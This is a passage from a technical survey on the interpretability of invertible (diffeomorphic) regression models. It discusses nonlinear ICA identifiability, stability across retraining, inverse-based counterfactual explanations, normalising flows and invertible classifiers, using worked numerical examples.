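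Smooth nonlinear mixing removes this guarantee. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, without further assumptions, infinitely many solutions have independent components, a result that *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) takes as its starting point. For example, two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1 remain independent Gaussians if each point is turned around the origin by 45 degrees times its squared distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) turns by 45 degrees and goes to (0.71, 0.71), while (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees and goes to (−2, 0). The map is smooth and invertible, but each new coordinate depends nonlinearly on both old ones.

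In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) extend this to every distribution with a density and two or more independent coordinates. They prove that infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve such a distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods that try to give each underlying factor, such as an object's shape or position, its own internal coordinate. They ran each combination of method and setting with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores for separating the factors, and the method together with its regularisation strength explained 59%, with the remaining 41% due to the seed.

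Those models had no labels, whereas a regression has a known answer for every training example. But that answer is a single number, so it fixes the coordinate that the readout uses and gives no direct information about the other eight coordinates in the Concrete model.

#### Adding information or restricting the maps

Additional information can restore identifiability. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that each data point comes with an observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of measurement. The sources must be independent once this variable is known, and their distributions must change with it. If n sources each have a distribution with k adjustable quantities, the auxiliary variable needs at least nk + 1 values whose effects differ enough. For example, two sources with changing means and variances require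 at least five values.

The sources are then identifiable up to a linear map and a separate transformation of each source, and further conditions usually reduce the linear map to a change of order. Gaussian sources whose means change but whose variances don't are again an exception, because a rotation remains undetermined. In a simulation with five sources and 40 time segments, the method's estimates had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true sources. Three methods that didn't use the segment labels failed to recover the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete data because they found an error in the proof. This limits the theorem's use in regression, where inputs are often counts or categories.

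For concrete samples, the auxiliary variable might be the plant that made each one. But the theorem would apply only if the internal coordinates were independent within each plant, and nothing in the FineMorphs objective encourages that.

Researchers have also tried restricting the maps. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves identifiability from assumptions about the mixing alone, without an auxiliary variable. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists further restrictions from earlier work, including nearly linear, piecewise affine and additive maps. It also describes methods that favour a sparse Jacobian, in which each output depends on only a few sources. One of these methods needs neither an auxiliary variable nor independent sources. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites a guarantee for conformal maps, which stretch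 equally in all directions at each point. Diffeomorphic regression allows many maps that are not conformal, including the stage in the running example.

The deformation cost is a softer restriction, and it has some support. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* argues that suitable regularisation allows approximate recovery of the sources when the mixing isn't too strongly nonlinear, and reports a success on images with medium-strength mixing. This makes a small deformation a better candidate for interpretation than a large one. But the method also looked for independent components, which diffeomorphic regression doesn't do.

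Coordinates may have no individual meaning even when the underlying factors are known. In *Twincher*, Gonoskov (2026) trains an invertible network using known factors, such as the position and orientation (pose) of an object in a simulated depth image. The network has to represent different poses differently, but it may spread each factor over several coordinates. Gonoskov aims to make the pose easy to calculate and says that the emphasis is not on identifiability. A regression designer who wants a coordinate to represent a known intermediate quantity would have to train that coordinate to match it.

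#### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same result up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the process that produced the data. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship is statistically but not structurally identifiable, because with enough data every fit gives the same slope even though the relationship isn't straight.

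A theorem guarantees that the internal representations of two runs nearly agree after a rotation, reflection or shift if the runs produce the same outputs and the map from representation to output meets two conditions. The map must be one-to-one, and it must change short distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. The readout of a regression usually isn't one-to-one, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

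The guarantee is also loose. The largest possible disagreement is

c × √(2L + L²) × diameter of the representation,

where c is about 18.8 in three dimensions. If the map changes distances by up to 1%, the limit is 2.7 times the diameter, which says almost nothing about two clouds of points placed on top of each other. Measurements are more informative. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier. After the best rotation and rescaling, the representations still differed by an average of 20.6% of the diameter.

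### Retraining and comparing the stages

An analyst can measure the same kind of agreement for a diffeomorphic regression:

1. Train the model about ten times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Compare the predictions on held-out inputs. If they differ substantially, the runs have learned different functions and their stages can't be expected to match.
3. Send the held-out inputs through each model and record their internal coordinates at several times in the flow.
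4. For each pair of runs, find the shift and the rotation or reflection that bring the two sets of points closest together. Fit them on half of the inputs and measure the remaining distance on the other half, as a fraction of the diameter.
5. Report only the statements about stages that hold in every run.

The alignment should allow only changes that leave the objective unchanged. A more flexible alignment, such as an arbitrary linear map, could hide real differences between the runs. In an ADA model, the analyst should use one rotation for the whole flow, because the rotation that leaves the objective unchanged turns the start and end of the flow together. If the model has affine stages between its diffeomorphisms, each diffeomorphism can have its own rotation.

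This check would show that the two chains for x1 + x2² have different internal stages. The first stage of the single-step chain moves the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) to (1, 0) and (5, 2), which are 4.5 units apart. The first stage of the chain with the detour moves them to (1, 0) and (−11, 2), which are 12.2 units apart. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation can align the two sets. The analyst could still report that the whole model adds x2², but not what the first stage contributes.

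For the Concrete model, the analyst can compare some quantities across runs without alignment, namely the coefficients of the linear part, the correction for each sample in megapascals and the column lengths of the first matrix. If the correction for one sample is between 6 and 7 megapascals in all ten runs, it is worth reporting, but if it ranges from −3 to 8, only the total prediction is worth reporting.

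Analysts who want comparable axes can apply linear ICA to the internal coordinates of each run. Nelson and colleagues tested this on the ResNet-18 pair. Matching the original coordinates one by one left a difference of 38.2% of the diameter. ICA reduced it to 31.2%, an improvement 40% as large as the best rotation achieved. The resulting axes are statistically convenient, but analysts would still have to find an engineering meaning for them.

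Changing the seed tests only the effect of the random start. Ten runs can agree simply because they share the same settings, so the analyst should also repeat the comparison with other kernel widths and with resampled training data. At the speeds that Lohr and Younes report, ten runs would take about 34 minutes on Concrete and more than nine days on Year.

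## Using the inverse to explain a single prediction

The best practical argument for invertibility is that an analyst can move a data point to a new internal position, run the stages backward and find the input values that would lead there. This works whatever the internal coordinates mean. If the model has no dummy dimensions, exactly one set of input values leads to each internal position.

The inverse gives a quick way to produce counterfactuals, which are inputs changed so that the model would have made a specified different prediction. People find them easy to use. *CeFlow* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an extra $51,000 of income would have led to approval.

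### Projecting onto a decision boundary

Zhuang and colleagues worked this idea out for classifiers. They treat an invertible classifier as an invertible map followed by a linear classifier, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the internal space. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the input x forward to its internal position t.
2. Find the nearest point on the boundary. If w · t + b is the difference between the two class scores, that point is t − ((w · t + b) / (w · w)) w.
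3. Run this point backward through the map to get an input x_p.
4. Give the difference x − x_p as the explanation.

To rank the inputs, they multiply each input's difference by the slope of the model at x_p and take the absolute value.

For a linear classifier, x_p is the nearest input on the boundary, so x − x_p describes the smallest change that reaches it. With a nonlinear map, the method instead finds the nearest boundary point in the internal space. The map stretches some distances and shrinks others, so a different input on the boundary may be much closer to x.

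Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, the points of two classes lay along interleaving half circles, and the plotted boundary followed this shape better when the network had more training data. But drawing the boundary of a classifier with two inputs doesn't require an inverse, because one can evaluate the classifier on a grid. The second problem had ten inputs, of which three mattered. The method identified those three, but so did a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees and has no inverse.

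The third test used a network that classified handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues show two eights turning into threes and two sevens turning into twos. The left half of an eight fades, and a line appears at the bottom of a seven. These changes make sense, but four examples are too few to show how often the method produces sensible changes. None of the tests involved a regression or checked whether an equally accurate network would give the same explanation.

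### The same recipe for a regression

A regression has no boundary to project onto, so the user has to supply a target. Let z be the internal position, a the list of readout weights, and y the current prediction. The shortest internal move that changes the prediction to a target T is

new z = z + ((T − y) / (a · a)) a.

The readout at the new position is y + (T − y), which is exactly T. Running the stages backward from that position gives the counterfactual without any search.

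In the running example, x1 + x2², the input (1, 2) has the internal position (5, 2) and the prediction 5. Suppose the target is 3. The readout weights are (1, 0), so the recipe moves the point to (3, 2). The inverse maps this point to the input (3 − 4, 2) = (−1, 2). The explanation is that the prediction would have been 3 if x1 had been 2 lower.

We can replace the second internal coordinate v with v − 0.5u. The stage is still smooth and invertible, and the readout still returns u, so every prediction stays the same. The input (1, 2) now has the internal position (5, −0.5), and the recipe moves it to (3, −0.5). Inverting this position gives v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1, so x2 is 1 and x1 is 3 − 1 = 2. The explanation is now that x1 should have been higher by 1 and x2 lower by 1.

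Both answers are valid counterfactuals, because the model predicts 3 for (−1, 2) and for (2, 1). But one implies that x1 was too high and the other that it was too low, even though the two models make the same prediction for every input. The answers differ only because the models have different second internal coordinates, which the readout does not use. If we replace v with v − c·u, the recipe returns x2 = 2 − 2c, so we can get any input whose prediction is 3 by choosing c.

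Neither answer is therefore the reason for the prediction of 5. The first leaves out x2, even though the slope at (1, 2) is four times as steep in x2 as in x1. The importance scores also depend on the choice of counterfactual. With (−1, 2), x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0. With (2, 1), x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 2. The second pair of scores adds up to 3, but the predictions differ by 2, so the scores fail the requirement that contributions add up to the difference in predictions.

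Training does limit this freedom. In a FineMorphs model, the rotations that leave the deformation penalty unchanged turn the internal point and the readout weights together, so they don't affect the recipe. A change such as v − 0.5u usually alters the penalty, and training selects the version with less deformation. But the amount of deformation has nothing to do with the changes that an engineer or a loan applicant could make. A different kernel width could lead to different advice.

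### Listing every counterfactual

An analyst can avoid the arbitrary choice by using the inverse to list all the inputs with the target prediction. In the example, these are (3 − v², v) for every value of v. The analyst can then find the best one by adjusting only v, since every input on the list already has a prediction of 3. With an ordinary network, the analyst would have to adjust both input variables while keeping the prediction at 3.

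The analyst still has to say what "best" means. The table compares four choices, with distances measured in a straight line from (1, 2).

| How the counterfactual was chosen | Counterfactual | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, original coordinates | (−1, 2) | −2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Recipe, v replaced by v − 0.5u | (2, 1) | +1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| Nearest input | (0.82, 1.48) | −0.18 | −0.52 | 0.55 |
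| Nearest input with x1 fixed | (1, 1.41) | 0 | −0.59 | 0.59 |

The last two rows are the same for both versions of the model, because they depend only on its predictions and on a distance between inputs. They are also much closer to the original input than the recipe's answers.

The recipe fails when the model has a dummy dimension. For example, a model for y = x² can map (x, z) to (x, z + x²) and read off the second coordinate, where z is a dummy coordinate that is 0 for every real input. For x = 2, the internal position is (2, 4). A target of 1 moves it to (2, 1), and the inverse returns (2, −3), which is not a real input because its dummy coordinate is −3. If the analyst resets that coordinate to 0, the input is x = 2 again and the prediction is 4. Finding the correct answers, x = 1 and x = −1, requires a search among the points where the dummy coordinate is 0. The baseline model of Lohr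 and Younes has a dummy dimension, so its users would also need to do this search.

Even without a dummy dimension, the inverse can return impossible inputs. A diffeomorphism covers the whole space, including concrete mixes with a negative amount of cement, and the method has no step to exclude them.

### Staying near real data

A normalising flow can help avoid unrealistic counterfactuals because it simplifies the distribution of the inputs, so a small step in its internal space, called the latent space, tends to lead from one realistic input to another. FineMorphs instead simplifies the relation between the inputs and the values being predicted.

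In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) use a flow to explain a separate predictor, which can be any differentiable model. They map the input to the flow's latent space, move it in small steps along the gradient of the prediction, and map the result back. For regression, they stop when the prediction reaches the target.

Following the slope in the input space often fails for images. The predictor has learned only from real images, so its slopes in unrealistic directions are arbitrary and can be very steep. The search then adds faint noise that changes the prediction but means nothing to a person. A search in the latent space avoids this because a small latent step changes the input by approximately

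step size × J Jᵀ × gradient of the prediction,

where J is the Jacobian of the map from latent space to inputs. Suppose the data lie close to a line, and a unit step in latent space moves a point by 1 along the line or by 0.01 across it. The matrix J Jᵀ then multiplies the gradient by 1 along the line and by 0.0001 across it. If the prediction's slope is 1 along the line and 10 across it, an ordinary step goes mostly away from the data. The latent step moves only 0.001 across for each unit along.

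Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions. The flow must be close enough to the data distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence that most of its probability lies where data can occur. The data must lie in a thin layer around a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. The steps must be small, because the calculation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. The movement away from the surface goes to zero as the layer's thickness goes to zero.

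The theorem describes a limit and gives no bound for a layer of a particular thickness. It also suits images better than many tables, because the thousands of pixels in a photograph vary together, while eight measurements of a concrete mix may fill much of their eight-dimensional space.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared 1,000 successful searches in the input space with 1,000 in the latent space, using data that lay on a helix in three dimensions. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the input-space searches and 0.01 for the latent-space searches.

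They also tested a regression that counted pedestrians in pictures of a shopping mall. They raised the predicted count to 10 in nearly empty scenes and lowered it almost to zero in busy ones. When they searched among the pixels, the network counted people who weren't there or missed people who clearly were. A second network, trained independently, did not make these errors. When they searched using the flow, pedestrians appeared at the edges of the picture or around dark areas, and the two networks' counts largely agreed.

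This is good evidence that flows can produce meaningful counterfactuals, but it doesn't support the claim that an invertible regression is explainable by construction, because the pedestrian counter was an ordinary neural network. The flow was a second model, fitted to the images, and it could help to explain any other model that makes predictions from the same images.

The flow's latent coordinates aren't unique either, because rotations that vary with the distance from the centre leave a normal distribution unchanged. Two flows can therefore fit the data equally well and give different counterfactuals, both of which may be realistic.

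Dombrowski and colleagues describe an earlier design that is closer to an invertible regression. In it, Sixt and colleagues train a linear classifier directly on a flow's latent coordinates, add the classifier's weight vector to a point's latent position and map the result back through the inverse. A linear regression on the same coordinates would allow the one-step recipe. However, a flow trained only on inputs is not trained to make the answers linear in its latent coordinates, so the predictions might be poor.

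### Counterfactuals for tables

Duong and colleagues apply a similar shift to tabular data. They average the latent positions of each class, add a multiple of the difference between two averages to the applicant's position, and invert the result. Categories such as occupation have no values in between, so the method adds noise to their codes to make them continuous. The printed formula takes the absolute value of the difference between the averages. That would push a coordinate up even where the target class has a lower average, so the difference should keep its sign. A regression has no classes to average, so its users would first have to group the answers into ranges.

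Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, use a flow in a different way. They search among the inputs themselves and minimise

distance from the original + λ × (penalty for the wrong prediction + penalty for low density).

The search uses the flow only for its density, which measures how common inputs like the candidate are in the target class. The second penalty is zero once the density reaches the median for the training data. The predictor can again be any differentiable classifier. For regression, a user could replace the first penalty with one on the gap between the prediction and the target.

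Retraining the model can also make a counterfactual untrue. An applicant may spend a year saving the recommended amount, only for the bank's updated model to reject the application again. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) train 40 versions of a classifier on resampled data and average their predicted probabilities. They then train a flow to learn which inputs are common at each level of agreement. The user sets the minimum agreement a counterfactual should have.

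The table shows their results for HELOC, a credit data set with 23 inputs scaled from 0 to 1. It gives the share of counterfactuals that received the desired decision from the original model, from models retrained with additional data, and from models trained on different data from the same source. The last column is the sum of the changes in all inputs.

| Classifier | Counterfactual method | Original model | Retrained with more data | Trained on different data | Total change |
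|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Wielopolski and colleagues | 99.7% | 79.5% | 65.4% | 1.79 |
| Neural network | Kostrzewa and colleagues, agreement 0.9 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 3.25 |
| Logistic regression | Wielopolski and colleagues | 99.6% | 42.3% | 41.7% | 1.80 |
| Logistic regression | Kostrzewa and colleagues, agreement 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 3.38 |

Even with logistic regression, which people can read directly, the advice usually failed after retraining, and more reliable advice required almost twice as much change. In regression, retraining shifts the prediction for a counterfactual rather than making it simply succeed or fail. An analyst who has trained ten versions of a model of concrete strength can run the proposed mix through all of them and report the range. A mix chosen to reach 40 megapascals is not a reliable recommendation if the other versions predict anything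 from 30 to 50.

The model may also be wrong about the changed input. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *LeapFactual* that a counterfactual just across a classifier's boundary may not belong to the new class. Their method uses flow matching, which trains a flow to predict the velocities along chosen paths. The method replaces information about the old class in an image's internal representation with information about the new class, and can continue past the boundary.

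A test on pictures of galaxies compared counterfactuals near the decision boundary with counterfactuals pushed further into the new class. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data had an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding the counterfactuals near the boundary to the training data lowered this to 79.7%, while adding those pushed further raised it to 82.4%. The counterfactuals near the boundary showed accurately where the classifier changed its decision, but many of them were apparently poor examples of their intended class.

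### What the user has to specify

Ha and Bender (2025) show in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* how much a counterfactual depends on the target prediction. They explained networks that predict a person's age from a photograph, using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, instead of normalising flows. For one face with a predicted age of 20, they set targets between 10 and 80, and a single counterfactual would have missed most of the changes they found. Reaching 40 mainly added an earring. Reaching 60 also changed the jaw and neck and reduced the volume of hair, and reaching 80 thinned the lips and eyebrows.

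The smallest change to an image's pixels is often not the smallest change to the face. Ha and Bender compared searching over pixels with searching in a latent space. The pixel search changed fewer of 40 listed facial attributes, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.6. But a second age predictor agreed better with the results of the latent search, where the average gap was 0.18 on an age scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for the pixel search.

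Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, build the distance into the training of a flow that carries images directly from one class to another. They pair each training image with the nearest image of the target class in the latent space of another network. When they paired images at random instead, the flow still changed the classifier's decision for 99.9% of small colour photographs, compared with 100% for nearest pairs. But the results resembled the original class less, scoring 125 instead of 117 on a standard measure of the difference between sets of images. So checking that the prediction changes can't show whether the distance was sensible. For concrete, the user has to decide how many days of ageing count as much as 10 kilograms of cement.

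An explanation should suggest changing only the inputs that someone can change. An engineer can add cement to the next mix but can't make an existing sample younger. Wielopolski and colleagues call this requirement actionability and list it with others, such as changing few inputs. The one-step recipe can't guarantee it, because the inverse may change every input at once. A search among the input points that give the target prediction can keep chosen inputs fixed, as in the row of the earlier table where x1 doesn't change.

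**Causal effects between inputs.** All the counterfactuals so far change some inputs and hold the others fixed, but in reality changing one input may change another. Suppose x1 falls by 1 whenever someone lowers x2 by 1. In the running example, lowering x2 from 2 to 1 then changes the input from (1, 2) to (0, 1), and the prediction falls to 1. With x1 held fixed, it would fall only to 2.

Answering the causal question requires a causal model, which neither invertibility nor a good fit provides. *DiffusionCounterfactuals* (2024) defines a causal counterfactual using a model in which each factor behind an image depends on its causes and some independent noise. An intervention changes one or more factors, the causal model recalculates the factors that depend on them, and a generator produces the new image. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) tests such methods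 on artificial digits with a known causal link between the digit and its slant. The method that best preserved the original images did so only because it often failed to make the requested change.

A change that moves the prediction may not change the true value. Ha and Bender noticed that their counterfactuals often added glasses to make young people look older. To check this, they added glasses to other photographs with a separate image editor, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average. The counterfactuals had correctly shown that glasses raise the model's prediction, even though wearing them doesn't change a person's age.

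## Comparing normalising flows and other invertible networks

Most invertible networks were designed to compute exact probability densities, to find engineering designs that meet a specification, or to find out what a classifier ignores, with explanations of predictions as a by-product. Comparing the families helps to separate what invertibility contributes to an explanation from what has to come from elsewhere.

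### Normalising flows and coupling layers

A normalising flow uses an invertible map φ from the data to a base distribution, usually a standard normal one, to assign a density to every data point x. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, gives the change-of-variables formula, which for a map from data to base distribution is

density at x = base density at φ(x) × |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the Jacobian of φ at x. The determinant corrects for changes in volume. If φ doubles the volume of a small region around x, the same probability occupies half as much space before the map as after it, so the density at x is twice the base density.

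Training maximises the average logarithm of this density over the data, which requires a determinant for every example. For a general matrix, that calculation takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so designers look for layers with cheap determinants. With two inputs, an affine coupling layer computes

u = x1 × exp(s(x2)) + t(x2) and v = x2.

One network computes the scale s and another the shift t. Suppose that for x2 = 2 they return s = 0.693 and t = −1.5. Because exp(0.693) is 2, the layer sends (1, 2) to (2 − 1.5, 2) = (0.5, 2). To recover the input, the computer feeds the unchanged coordinate 2 into the same two networks, gets the same s and t, and calculates (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.

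The Jacobian has rows (2, c) and (0, 1), where c depends on the slopes of the two networks. Its determinant is 2 × 1 − c × 0 = 2, whatever c is. The standard normal distribution has a density of 0.019 at (0.5, 2), so the flow's density at (1, 2) is 2 × 0.019 = 0.038. The running example, (x1 + x2², x2), is a coupling layer with s = 0 and t = x2². A full flow stacks many layers and changes which coordinates stay fixed from layer to layer.

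A coupling layer's inverse and determinant can be computed with any networks for s and t, so an invertible layer may contain two ordinary opaque networks. In diffeomorphic regression, the kernel and the deformation penalty at least limit how abruptly the velocities change from place to place, but a coupling layer has no such limit unless its designer adds one.

Some normalising flows use a differential equation, as diffeomorphic regression does. Along each path, the logarithm of the density falls at a rate equal to the divergence of the velocity field. The divergence is the sum of the rates at which each velocity component changes along its own coordinate. The running example's velocity, (x2², 0), has zero divergence, so the density stays the same along the path from (1, 2) to (5, 2).

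The two kinds of model can share an architecture and differ only in what they are trained for. A flow fitted to the ingredients and ages in the Concrete data would describe which mixes are common but would contain no information about their strength.

Engineers also use coupling layers to work backwards from a desired result. *Generative Design of a Gas Turbine Combustor Using Invertible Neural Networks* (Krüger, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2025) describes each combustor by six geometrical parameters, such as the diameter of a mixing tube and the number of fuel holes. Simulations give each design's pressure loss, how unevenly its fuel and air mix, and how fast its pressure oscillations grow. The user chooses values for these three performance measures, and the inverse network generates several designs.

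Krüger and colleagues then run new simulations on some of the proposed designs. They need this check because the inverse is exact only for the network, which approximates the simulation. The method gives the engineer several designs to choose from but doesn't explain why any of them performs well.

### Why a density depends on the coordinates

An analyst might use a flow's density to flag unusual inputs before relying on a prediction. Suppose a flow is fitted to the age of concrete in days and gives 3-day samples ten times the density of 90-day samples. A colleague fits a second flow to the natural logarithm of the age. The slope of the logarithm is 1/age, so the new density is the old one multiplied by the age, and the ratio becomes 10 × 3/90, or one third. The 90-day sample is therefore more unusual under the first flow and less unusual under the second, even if both flows fit the data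 perfectly.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an invertible change of coordinates can change which points have the highest density. A standard normal distribution in three dimensions has its highest density at the centre. If we describe the same points by their distance from the centre and two angles, the density is multiplied by the distance squared, so it is zero at the centre and highest at a distance of 1.41.

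Under weak assumptions, an invertible map can also spread any distribution evenly over a cube. Every point then has the same density, so a density threshold can't single any out. Other maps reverse the ranking, so that the rarest points get the highest density. Le Lan and Dinh construct such a map by changing only one coordinate. A more refined test, based on whether a point's log-density is close to the average, also fails because every point in the evenly filled cube passes.

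*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through an example where rare signal events should stand out from ordinary background events. After a change of variables, the background has no low-density region left, so searching for low density misses the signal.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a point is an outlier should not depend on the choice of coordinates. An engineer may have good reasons to prefer one scale over another, such as measuring the age of concrete in days. Those reasons are prior knowledge about concrete, and Le Lan and Dinh ask users to state such assumptions openly.

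A change of units is harmless because it multiplies every density by the same constant. Comparing two models' densities at the same point is also safe because the determinants cancel. Neither case covers the density thresholds in flow-based counterfactuals.

### What invertible classifiers keep and what they use

Many researchers believed that image classifiers succeed by discarding irrelevant detail layer by layer. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this with a classifier that discards nothing until its last step. Apart from some rearranging of pixels, each block splits the data into two halves, a and b, and computes

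new a = b and new b = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary network with three layers of image filters. To undo the block, the computer takes b from new a and subtracts F(b) from new b. Other classifiers shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. i-RevNet instead rearranges the pixels into a smaller grid with more values at each place, which loses nothing. Because F has kinks, the blocks are continuous in both directions but aren't strictly diffeomorphisms.

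The test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. i-RevNet misclassified 26.7% of the validation images, compared with 24.7% for a standard network of similar size. A wider version matched that lower error rate but needed 181 million parameters, compared with the standard network's 26 million. Running the smaller i-RevNet backwards from its last layer rebuilt the images with an average relative error of 0.000003. A network can evidently classify images well without discarding detail in its early layers.

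The reconstruction shows what the last layer keeps but not what the classifier uses, since a network that returned its input unchanged would also allow a perfect reconstruction. Other measurements are better evidence of use. When the final features were averaged over image positions, a simple classifier for 100 of the categories lost little accuracy until it had fewer than about 200 principal components of these features. At a typical image, which had 150,528 coordinates, the Jacobian's 10,000 largest singular values accounted for 97% of the sum of all the squared singular values. Most small changes to an image therefore barely change its internal representation, even though the inverse can recover them.

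#### Swapping what the classifier ignores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used this kind of network to study what a classifier ignores. They removed the final projection, so the network has as many outputs as inputs. For ImageNet, 1,000 outputs serve as class scores, and the rest don't affect the predicted class. This network misclassified 29.5% of the validation images, about as many as some standard networks.

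The experiment combines two images:

1. Run both images forwards.
2. Take the class scores from the first image and all the ignored outputs from the second.
3. Run the combination backwards to get a new image.

The new image looks like the second image, but the classifier gives it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 categories. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in a standard network, ResNet-152, so invertibility didn't cause it. But the standard network required thousands of optimisation steps per image and gave only approximate matches, while the invertible one needed a single backward pass.

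A simpler test used two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The trained network classified all 100,000 new points correctly. Even so, any point on the inner sphere could move to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

The ignored outputs can contain as much information about the answer as the class scores do. On handwritten digits, the class scores had an error of 0.39%, while a second classifier trained only on the ignored outputs had an error of 0.34%. Ordinary training rewards correct class scores but doesn't require the network to use every relevant feature.

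Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to predict the digit from the ignored outputs, while the main network was trained to prevent this. They also added a normalising-flow objective for the ignored outputs. The error of the class scores stayed almost the same, at 0.38%, while the error when predicting the digit from the ignored outputs rose to 27.7%.

They then tested whether this made the classifier more reliable when an easy clue disappears. In one training set, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test images had textures assigned at random.

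| Clue in the training images | Standard network | Invertible network, ordinary training | Invertible network, added objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

These are error rates on the changed test images. All the networks had error rates below 1% on images that still contained the clue. The added objectives reduced errors on the changed images considerably, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

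An analyst can run the same swap on a regression. In the running example, the model maps the input (1, 2) to the internal position (5, 2), and (3, 1) to (4, 1). Combining the prediction from the first position, 5, with the ignored coordinate from the second, 1, gives (5, 1), which the inverse maps to the input (4, 1). The model therefore predicts 5 for both (1, 2) and (4, 1).

For concrete, an engineer could judge whether the two mixes in such a pair should be equally strong. Changing the ignored coordinates would produce a different second mix with the same predicted strength, so the comparison would still be a fair test. A dummy dimension complicates this test, as it does the search for counterfactuals.

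### Translating hidden coordinates into named concepts

Researchers can also use an invertible network to interpret another model. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses one to translate the hidden representation of an existing network into groups of coordinates called factors. Each factor should stand for one concept, such as the colour of a digit. Because the translation is invertible, an analyst can change one factor, translate back and run the rest of the original network on the changed representation. The original network is unchanged, so it keeps its accuracy.

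The names of the concepts come from supervision. To define "animal species", for instance, someone has to supply pairs of images that show the same species. Training then makes the species factor similar within each pair and the other factors unrelated. If there are too few labelled images, a user can draw two sketches that differ in one respect, such as roundness, and the method generates training images with that difference. Esser and colleagues also offer a version without supervision, but the user has to work out afterwards what each factor means.

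No list of concepts covers everything in a representation, so one residual factor holds whatever is left. In a test with coloured digits, each of two networks had a representation with 64 coordinates. The method assigned coordinates according to how strongly paired images agreed:

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, trained to reproduce the image | 12 | 19 | 33 |
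| Classifier, trained to recognise the digit | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The classifier has fewer coordinates for colour, as expected if it partly ignores colour. But in both cases, about half of the representation is not assigned to a named concept.

This design partly answers Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. Translating the representation and then back gives exactly the original prediction, so the two models' predictions can't differ. A factor's label can still be wrong. The explanation also lacks compositional coverage, because the translation doesn't show how the rest of the original network turns the factors into a prediction.

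In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) extend the method to information that a model discards. They first train an autoencoder, whose representation retains nearly everything in the image. An invertible network then separates the part that the studied model keeps from the part it discards. By sampling different values for the discarded part, an analyst can generate several realistic images that the model represents identically and see what varies among them.

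For the final output of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the images scored 27.4 on a standard measure of difference from real images, compared with 352.6 for an earlier method that didn't account for the dropped information. Rombach and colleagues also translate the result into named concepts, again using image pairs, because they don't think meaningful factors can be found reliably without supervision.

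The models under study are ordinary networks, so an analyst can get this benefit of invertibility without making the predictor invertible. In a regression, the supervision may even make the network unnecessary. With concrete, for example, one could define a concept using pairs of samples with the same water-to-cement ratio, but an engineer who can name that ratio can also calculate it and add it as an input to a linear regression.

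### Designs that add structure

#### A regression on a few features

The feature-learning method of Verdière and colleagues keeps only the first few coordinates of a diffeomorphism as features and fits a second function to them. At each training point, the method takes the gradient of the true function and removes the part that lies in the directions in which the features change. Training minimises the average squared length of the remainder, which measures how much of the function's behaviour the features miss.

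At (1, 2), the function x1 + x2² has gradient (1, 4). If the only feature is x1, the part of this gradient that doesn't lie along the feature's gradient is (0, 4), with a squared length of 16. If the feature is x1 + x2², nothing remains. Verdière and colleagues prove that the smallest possible mean squared prediction error is at most a constant times the average of this squared length over the inputs. The proof relies on a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary when its slopes are small on average. They can calculate the constant only in special cases, such as linear features of normally distributed inputs, so an analyst usually can't report a number for the bound.

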